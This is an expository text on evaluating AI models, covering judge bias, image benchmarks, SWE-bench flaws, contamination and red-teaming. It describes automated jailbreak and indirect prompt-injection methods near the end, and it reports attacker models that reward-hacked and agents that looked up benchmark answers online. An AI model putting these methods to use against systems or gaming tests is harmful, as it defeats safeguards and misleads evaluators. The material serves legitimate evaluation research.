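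Favouritism towards a model's own answers is harder to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model that picks its own answer may have written the better one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate favouritism from answer quality. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them. They then selected pairs of answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10.

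Each of the 20 models chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders. The researchers counted only the cases in which it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they gave the same model pairs written by two other models, designated one answer in each pair and counted how often the model chose that answer both times. The difference is the measure of bias:

β = share for its own answers − share for other models' answers.

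LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others', so a tester can't assume the direction of this bias.

The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for length and style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A model that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. Either answer in a baseline pair could be the designated one, so the baseline is, on average, half the share of pairs in which the model makes the same choice in both orders. This makes it a useful measure of order bias. Llama 3.2 3B had a baseline of 0.7%, which suggests that it almost never chose the same answer in both orders.

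Both distort the ranking, so a tester who wants a fair one doesn't need to determine which is happening. It is safer to use a judge model from a family that isn't being ranked. The tester should also remove the models' names, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels showing who wrote an answer can bias the verdict in either direction. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these was chosen overall.

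### What human raters add

Testers still check other oracles against human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. Yang and colleagues spent about $78 to score 2,000 answers with two judge models. They estimate that three human ratings per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

Human ratings also depend on what raters are asked. Kamath and colleagues asked raters separately whether each generated picture matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed. They needed only the first answer, but asking both questions discouraged raters from rejecting a correct picture because it was ugly. Even with simple prompts and clear instructions, all three raters agreed on only 85% of the pictures.

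Choosing the better of two outputs is often easier than scoring each one, and public "arenas" rank models from many such choices. However, forcing a choice between nearly equal answers adds noise, so raters should be able to declare a tie. The winner may also be unacceptable. If two messages both promise refunds that the shop doesn't give, the more pleasant one would still win.

### How GenEval lost touch with human judgement

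GenEval is a benchmark from 2023 that tests whether image generators follow simple prompts. Its 553 prompts cover single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts and positions. One program finds the objects in each picture and draws rectangles around them, CLIP identifies their colours, and the rectangles' coordinates are used to check whether, for example, one object is left of another. At its release, the automated grades matched human judgements on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the human raters were unanimous. Many developers adopted GenEval as a standard measure of progress.

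Kamath and colleagues tested whether the unchanged grader still worked for newer generators. They used eight generators, six of which also received rewritten prompts, and had three people judge every picture. This gave 23,226 human judgements. The results without rewriting include:

| Generator | GenEval's grader | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
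| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The grader ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, whereas people ranked it first. The grader failed 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, while people failed only 6.9%, so at least 72% of the failures it reported for Gemini were pictures that people accepted. Developers were often reporting improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, though its error had reached 17.7 points. The benchmark was also saturated, since the four newest generators all scored at least 94.8% when prompts were rewritten and people did the grading.

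Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement benchmark drift. They attribute it to pictures becoming less and less like those the grader's models can handle. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) shows similar errors when a picture's artistic style was rare in an object detector's training data. The grader also had some faults from the start. For example, it can mark a correct picture of a suitcase under a table as wrong because the rectangles around the two objects overlap.

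Part of the gap could have appeared even if the grader had not become less accurate. A grader that always rejects 20% of correct pictures and accepts 20% of wrong ones would report about 46% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, close to the human score of 42.5%, because most of its errors cancel out. It would report about 76% for Gemini, because Gemini makes few wrong pictures, so almost nothing offsets the correct ones that are rejected. Both figures are close to the grader's real results. Agreement with humans on average scores for weak models is therefore poor evidence that a grader will work for strong ones.

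A second experiment gives better evidence of real drift. Kamath and colleagues took three judge models released between August 2024 and September 2025 and asked each whether a picture matched its whole prompt. Each judge was good at telling correct pictures from incorrect ones when the generator was older than the judge, but got worse with newer generators.

### Scoring one atom at a time

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder and to resist this drift. It divides a prompt into atoms, which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: three, pink, pigs, jumping over and sheep. The benchmark has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms.

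According to human raters, the best result came from Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts. It got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the complete prompts. Multiplication explains most of the difference. If every atom has an independent 85% chance of being right, the chance of getting all n right is 0.85ⁿ:

| Atoms in the prompt | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 32% |
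| 10 | 20% |

The average over all eight lengths is 37%, close to the measured 35.8%. Real atoms are neither independent nor equally difficult. Qwen-Image, for example, drew the right object 99% of the time but put objects in the right relative position only 60% of the time. Average accuracy on the longest prompts was close to zero for the four newest generators.

The automatic grader for GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA, asks a judge model one question per atom, such as whether the pigs are pink. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so none of the atoms is left out. For each question, the program records the probability p_i that the judge model gives to the right answer. It then calculates two averages over the N atoms:

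atom score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

prompt score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

Suppose four atoms get 0.95 and the fifth gets 0.10 because the pigs are grey. The atom score is 0.78 and the prompt score is 0.61. The prompt score penalises the one clear failure more heavily, but it still gives a wrong picture more than 0.5. The average prompt score can therefore exceed the share of correct pictures. Gemini's average was 44.6%, while people accepted 31.0% of its pictures.

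Given one correct and one incorrect picture, Soft-TIFA scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt. Its accuracy also fell less when Kamath and colleagues used it on generators newer than the judge model. They warn that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period. They recommend open judge models, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one and make old results impossible to reproduce.

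In *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026), a program checks each picture against the prompt's requirements, then edits it or generates a new one if something is wrong. This raised one open generator's Soft-TIFA prompt score on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5%, using an average of 13.6 generations or edits per prompt. The higher score is for the whole loop, not the generator alone. People should also check some of the final pictures, because a system that searches for pictures that pass automatic checks may find ones that pass without meeting the prompt's requirements.

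Atom-by-atom grading is not the best choice for every requirement. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic measures with human scores for 2,400 pictures from older generators. One question-based measure correlated with human scores at 0.77 for colour but only 0.30 for three-dimensional positions. No measure was best in all eight categories, so a tester should validate a grader separately for each property.

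### GenOlympiad and visible evidence

Even one atom can be too difficult for a judge model to assess by looking at the whole picture. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, released a benchmark in October 2026 with 801 difficult prompts, including one for 23 dice that add up to 131. Its grader works in stages:

1. A judge model answers easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice and whether their top faces are visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero.
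2. For most hard questions, the grader marks its evidence on the picture. It draws a box around each die, or extends the needle of a compass to see whether it points at the sun.
3. The judge model checks whether the boxes or lines are in the right place, and the grader tries again if they aren't.
4. A fixed script counts the boxes, adds up the numbers on the dice and decides whether each requirement is met.
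5. If the grader can't mark the evidence reliably after several attempts, it withholds the task instead of guessing.

The judge model no longer has to count and add in one step, and a person can look at the boxes to see why a picture failed. On 117 questions that needed such evidence, the judge model agreed with people 68.4% of the time without the marks and 91.5% with them. Over all 365 questions in the human study, the grader agreed with people 95.3% of the time. It was slightly too strict, rejecting 13 of the 187 answers that people accepted and accepting 4 of the 178 that people rejected.

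The strict score is the percentage of graded tasks in which a picture meets every hard requirement. The relaxed score gives partial credit.

| System | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code | 37.5 | 52.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
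| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |

The top two are language models that wrote a web page to draw each picture. They followed the prompts better than the image generators, but both scored 4.61 out of 10 on an automatic measure of attractiveness, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Rewriting prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score. The largest gain was on tasks that require a calculation, where the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, probably because GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the answer and described what to draw in the prompt. On spatial tasks, however, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Rewriting with PromptEnhancer-32B made almost no difference overall, so the benefit depends on the rewriting model.

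Withholding tasks avoids unreliable grades but can distort comparisons. The grader withheld more tasks for weaker generators, and some of their pictures may have been ungradable because the objects were unrecognisable. Leaving out such failures raises a generator's score. If a generator passes 64 of 640 graded tasks and the grader withholds another 160, its reported score is 10%, but the true figure could be from 8% (if all the withheld pictures were wrong) to 28% (if all were right). Testers should report this range alongside the score.

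The choice of prompts also affects the ranking. Hu and colleagues used five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, to filter out easy tasks, and acknowledge that this may have lowered those generators' scores. None of the image generators in the table was among the five, so their lead over the older versions may partly result from the filtering.

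## What can a fixed benchmark show?

A fixed benchmark gives different systems the same test, so their scores are easy to compare. Developers can also run it before each release to check for regressions, which are losses of an ability that an earlier version had. Anthropic learned from a lower score on one evaluation that its instruction to keep answers short had harmed coding.

A benchmark score depends on the whole system under test, so a comparison between models is fair only if the rest of the setup also stays the same. SWE-bench, for example, asks models to fix real software bugs. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a run in which SWE-bench's organisers tested current models with one simple agent program, because the scores didn't come from the companies that make the models. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a 500-task version, described in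 its *SWE-bench Verified*. It normally gives every model the same prompt, tools and token limits, and it leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. When it upgraded the tools, computing environment and limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly although the models were the same.

### From the questions to a claim

A score directly shows only how a system did on the questions it was given. *Measuring what Matters* uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to distinguish the steps between a score and a claim about an ability. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve word problems, and a program gives a point for each final answer that matches the stored one.

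Suppose a model gets 95% of the problems in GSM8K right. Concluding that it reasons well about mathematics assumes that the program marked the answers correctly, that the problems are representative of others like them, and that solving them takes reasoning. Each assumption can fail. The program may reject a right answer because it is in an unexpected format. A model may plan the solution correctly but make an arithmetic mistake, which GSM8K counts as a failure of reasoning. To avoid this, the reviewers suggest asking the model for an expression such as 4 × 6 + 3 and letting a program calculate it. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more support for claims about logical reasoning in general.

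The choice of questions can limit what a benchmark shows in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore can't show how well a model will do with larger numbers. To measure that, a tester could write a second version of each question, in which 12 × 15 becomes 1,247 × 3,589, and report both scores.

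### A review of 445 benchmarks

Such gaps are common in published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered the same questions about each article, covering what the benchmark measured, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

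| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definition contested, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

A definition is contested when researchers disagree about it, as they do about "harmlessness". Two benchmarks can then use the same word for different things and rank models differently without either being wrong. The last figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts authors who offered any evidence of validity, including an argument that their tasks resemble real work, rather than benchmarks that are valid.

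Many benchmarks also used convenience sampling, which means choosing questions because they were easy to get. According to the review's results section, 12.3% of benchmarks used only this method and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. A later section gives the total as 27.0%. Either total could be correct.

The percentages are rough for other reasons too. Two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a variant of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, so its findings may not apply to some of the best-known tests.

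### Estimating validity from the scores

Both arguments about a benchmark's design and patterns in its scores can be evidence for its validity. Kearns (2025) examined the scores in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate, which is called convergent validity. But if two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other and just as strongly with a geography quiz, they lack discriminant validity and may not measure anything specific to mathematics.

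Psychologists often express this idea with a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one system's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, L shows how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is error. Researchers can observe only x, so they estimate the rest from the scores of many systems.

With language models, this method tends to find one general factor behind almost every score. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which such a factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the results of 591 models. Kearns suspects that these factors mainly reflect size, since bigger models do better at nearly everything. Earlier evidence for this is mixed, because size explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor.

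Kearns therefore included size in the calculation. In this version, each ability is

ability = w log(n) + r,

where n is the number of weights in the language model, w is how much the ability grows with size, and r is the part that size doesn't explain. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions, which covered tasks such as recognising sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

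This version fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and the dominant general factor disappeared. Kearns also left out one group of questions at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18 groups, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted group to predict the highest 20%. These predictions were more accurate than those of an existing method that also estimates abilities from benchmark scores.

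These results support treating size and ability separately, but they are far from enough to validate a benchmark. All 19 groups come from the same collection and use the same format, so predicting one from the others is much easier than predicting how well a model will do a job. Many of the models may also be closely related. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of the models in a similar collection as redundant, whereas Kearns kept nearly every model with complete results. The method also needs scores from many models, which a new benchmark doesn't have.

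### When the answers are in the training data

Contamination can make a score misleading even when the questions are well chosen, because a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Contamination is often accidental. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of training data. Even restricted benchmarks can leak this way. Some developers may also deliberately train on test questions to improve their ranking, according to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025).

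A model can benefit from its training data without having seen the test question itself. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) also counts it as contamination when the model has read the material behind a question, or has seen so many questions with the same structure that it can skip the intended reasoning. Whether this matters depends on what the score is used to claim. Reading the source material is a good way to prepare for a test of knowledge, but it undermines a test of reasoning.

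Testers can check whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions by searching its training data for them. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the data, and a search for matching words misses paraphrases, which can still raise scores. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web instead, on the assumption that a question found online is probably in at least one model's training data. Testers can use this method to flag suspect questions, but not to find out which models have seen them.

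Testers can also compare a model's scores on the original questions and on altered copies. A problem about Ana buying 4 boxes of 6 pencils could become one about Tomás buying 7 boxes of 8 pens. *Benchmark Contamination* recommends choosing the alterations before scoring and reporting both scores. The new numbers need to be about as easy as the old ones, or the score may drop only because the arithmetic got harder.

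Testers can also check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data end. Suppose a model scores 70% on the earlier questions and 50% on the later ones. The later questions may be harder, so the tester also gives both sets to an older model whose training data end before any of them appeared. If the older model scores 45% and 40%, difficulty explains about 5 of the 20 points, and contamination could explain the other 15.

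Some methods look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a statistically careful version that uses the order of the questions in a benchmark's file. This order is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should find it no more probable than a shuffled one. For such a model, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of being more probable than all of 99 random shuffles. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss a model that was trained on the questions separately from different websites.

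Likelihood methods that examine single questions are weaker. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that the likelihoods modern models assign to seen and unseen text overlap too much to tell the two apart reliably. Reasoning models are even harder to check, because developers may train them on long worked solutions that outsiders never see.

Proof that a model has seen a question doesn't show that this changed its answer. *Excess Separability* cites experiments by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised test items without always using what they had memorised. Testing the model on altered copies or newer questions is more useful, because it estimates how much the score depends on familiar material.

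### The life of SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, gives a model the code of an open-source Python project and a report of a problem with it. The model must change the code without seeing the tests that will grade the change. The change must pass every test, including some that fail on the old code because of the problem and others that check that everything else still works.

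Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected good solutions, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each task in a sample of 1,699. It published the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in AI coding. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 tasks were faulty.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them, and this can happen well below 100% if some tasks are faulty. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited.

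In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. For example, one task was based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three problems. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

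The audited tasks were unusually hard, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That figure represents about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best result at the time. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a good programmer could fail.

Models could pass some of these tasks through contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a reference to the later version of the software that introduced it.

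OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model checked their replies for details they should not have had. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that all three had been trained on some of the material. It doesn't show how much that training raised each model's score, which readers would need to know to compare them.

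In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same switch for the center's AI progress dashboard. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

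A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed about a third or more of the broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, so errors in the tests can raise a score as well as lower it.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even fair tests check only whether code works. The people who maintain a software project also care whether new code is readable and fits the existing code. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much this matters. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them.

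The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, even though the projects had merged them into their main code. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

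Some rejections were about style, but others happened because the change failed to fix the problem or broke other code. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better, since the models had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human programmer would. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the human baseline and make the models look worse. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

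Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, designed the FrontierCode benchmark to reflect maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the other criteria it meets and how they are weighted.

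One task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line of a long warning with the new function and the rest with the old method. The output is correct, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the warning would be split in two. The maintainer treated this as a blocking fault.

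Several grading methods address weaknesses in older benchmarks. A language model can adapt the tests to the names a solution uses, so that a good solution doesn't fail because of a name like `get_annotation`. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. Judge models assess qualities such as readability, but they may have the biases described earlier.

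Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of FrontierCode in October. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria test thoroughness. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when a similar piece of code has the same bug, and a good programmer would fix both.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Drop in points |
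|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points, so the new version separates them much more clearly. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, which shows that the choice of tasks and criteria affects the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores.

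The scores can differ from the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because a solution with no blocking faults can still lose points for style. The share without blocking faults is therefore at least as high as the score, which means at least 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The criteria are also only a prediction of what maintainers would decide. Cognition could test this prediction as METR did, by asking maintainers who had not written the criteria to review a sample of the solutions.

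### Private and refreshed tests

Lu and colleagues have no current plans to publish FrontierCode's tasks, because they want to keep them out of training data. Keeping the tasks private makes direct contamination much less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the benchmark. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because that benchmark's tasks and tests are public. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but outsiders cannot repeat that analysis without access to the tasks.

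Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark "Not enough info" and takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because the comparison includes its agent program, Devin. Cognition could reduce this problem by letting independent auditors examine a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

Keeping a test private doesn't prevent every kind of overfitting. If developers repeatedly choose the model version that scores best on it, they gradually fit the model to the test without ever seeing a question.

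Organisers can instead replace the questions regularly. LiveCodeBench does this with programming problems, so testers can use ones published after a model was trained. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that such a benchmark needs continuous maintenance. Scores from different dates are also harder to compare than on a fixed benchmark, since a rise from 60% in March to 65% in October may reflect easier questions. To check this, testers can rerun the older model on the new questions, as long as its maker still offers it.

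Neither approach is enough if an agent can look up answers during the test. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that agents found solutions to its public tasks on the internet. Its organisers now score such runs as zero and require a full record of every run that passes. Epoch AI blocks internet access when it runs SWE-bench Verified and deletes the later history of each project, which contains the human fix. These restrictions keep looked-up answers from inflating the score, but programmers search the web at work, so blocking access also makes the test less like the job it is supposed to represent.

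## How does red-teaming find failures that fixed tests miss?

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a system behave badly. Testers can use each response to decide what to try next, whereas a fixed test stays the same however the system responds. If a shop's AI assistant refuses to reveal another customer's address, testers can ask again in a different language or spread the request over several messages.

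Red-teaming can give a different result from a fixed test. On a fixed set of prompts, Anthropic's models had produced less toxic text when they first received 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack the models, and those given the 14 examples were about as easy to attack as those given only one ordinary example. The researchers suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less hostile than the human attackers' prompts.

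*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, which were meant to anticipate Soviet threats. In computer security, a red team imitates an attacker to help defenders protect a system. The term is broader in AI, where *STAR* (2024) applies it to any hostile probing of a system, including probing for harms to society.

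A red-teaming exercise has six parts:

- a harm to look for, such as revealing a customer's address
- the testers' access, which may be limited to sending messages or extend to the model's weights
- a way of proposing inputs, by people or by a program
- a success rule, which decides which responses count as failures
- a budget of attempts, hours or money
- a report of what the testers tried as well as what worked.

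### Human red teams

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. An attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of catching bad behaviour, and the workers' choices provided data for training a model to score harmfulness. At the end, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 and considered about 35% of their attacks successful.

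Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types of model showed no clear trend with size. One type generated 16 replies each time and offered only the two that scored as least harmful. It was especially hard to attack, but its replies tended to be evasive.

The attacks were less varied than one would expect from their number. About 50 crowdworkers produced 80% of them. Workers were paid per set of five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a sentence template. Nobody asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers also knew of successful role-playing attacks that the crowdworkers had not found. For some requests, such as those for instructions for making weapons, workers without the relevant expertise could not tell whether the answer would work.

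Expert testers can widen the range of harms that a red team finds. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the red team for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 was made up of specialists chosen for their fields. Like the crowdworkers in the Anthropic study, they found harms involving bias, harassment and disinformation, but they also covered copyright and trademarks, which that study did not. Their expertise may not be the only reason for the wider coverage, since an image generator can reproduce a logo or a cartoon character more directly than a chatbot can. Testers of image generators also need to check images from several seeds for each prompt, because a harmless prompt may produce a protected character in only some of them.

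Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), the team first concentrated on ordinary security flaws and on inputs that fool older machine-learning models, before expanding its work. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) argues that no single internal team has all the necessary technical, language and regional knowledge. The company has given unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of outside specialists to join its tests. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI also planned to hire outside red-teaming organisations to test for misuse in cyberattacks.

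Other organisations invite the public to red-team models. The testing company Gray Swan has run 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that these competitions have included 8.5 million conversations with 147 models. NIST, the American standards agency, considers competitions particularly useful for models that already resist well-known attacks. Its analysis of one competition found that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A tester with a small budget could therefore search for attacks on the most robust system first, then try the successful ones on the others.

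Red-teaming by the public brings in more people and more varied approaches, while experts are better at judging whether a response would really help someone cause harm. A developer can use both by having the public search for ways past the safeguards and having experts grade the responses in their own fields.

### Automated search

A program can run the search in four steps:

1. One language model, the attacker, proposes inputs.
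2. The system under test, or target, responds to each input.
3. A judge scores the responses.
4. The scores influence what the attacker proposes next.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write 500,000 questions that one person might ask another, then put them to a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier labelled 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Only about 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset. The method therefore found many failures that ordinary users might come across by accident.

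The researchers then used the scores in three ways. They showed the attacker some of its successful questions as examples, trained it on those questions, or trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high scores. With reinforcement learning, more than 40% of the questions produced an offensive reply. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to keep asking what people would do if they were invisible.

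The reward encourages this repetition. Suppose an attacker knows three types of question, which succeed 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. Using them equally gives an average success rate of 30%, while using only the first gives 40%. The attacker gets the same reward for finding a failure the thousandth time as the first, so it has no incentive to look for others. A high success rate may therefore reflect a single weakness. Perez and colleagues limited the problem by penalising the attacker for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as the human ones.

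Another solution is to reward novelty directly. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a language model write a varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking success. Their attacker then made several attempts at each goal. After the first attempt, its reward was

novelty = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

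reward = success × novelty × length factor.

The reward includes a length factor because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look new by adding irrelevant text. Multiplying the scores keeps the attacker from neglecting one aim for another. An attempt that scores 1 for success and 0.1 for novelty earns 0.1, while one that scores 0.5 on both earns 0.25. If the scores were added, the repetitive attempt would earn more, 1.1 compared with 1.

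Beutel and colleagues compared several methods of making GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe text. A diversity score of 0 would mean all the attacks were practically the same.

| Method | Success | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting an untrained attacker | 1% | 0.24 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 |
| An earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 |
| Varied goals, one attempt each in training | 89% | 0.11 |
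| Varied goals and novelty over several attempts | 86% | 0.15 |

The last method kept most of the success rate and recovered much of the diversity. But an attack counted as successful if a general moderation classifier flagged the reply for any reason. When the researchers checked whether attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the last method succeeded only 3% of the time and the one above it 15%. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier rather than achieve their goals. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

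The method worked better on indirect prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a tool's output contains instructions that the model's user never intended. Success depended only on whether the model followed the particular instruction, so the attacker couldn't earn a reward by doing something easier. The success rate rose from 2% with an untrained attacker to 42% with a trained one, while diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.20.

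Novelty scores also have weaknesses. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from the earlier novelty method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher diversity score. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for differing from past attempts can encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

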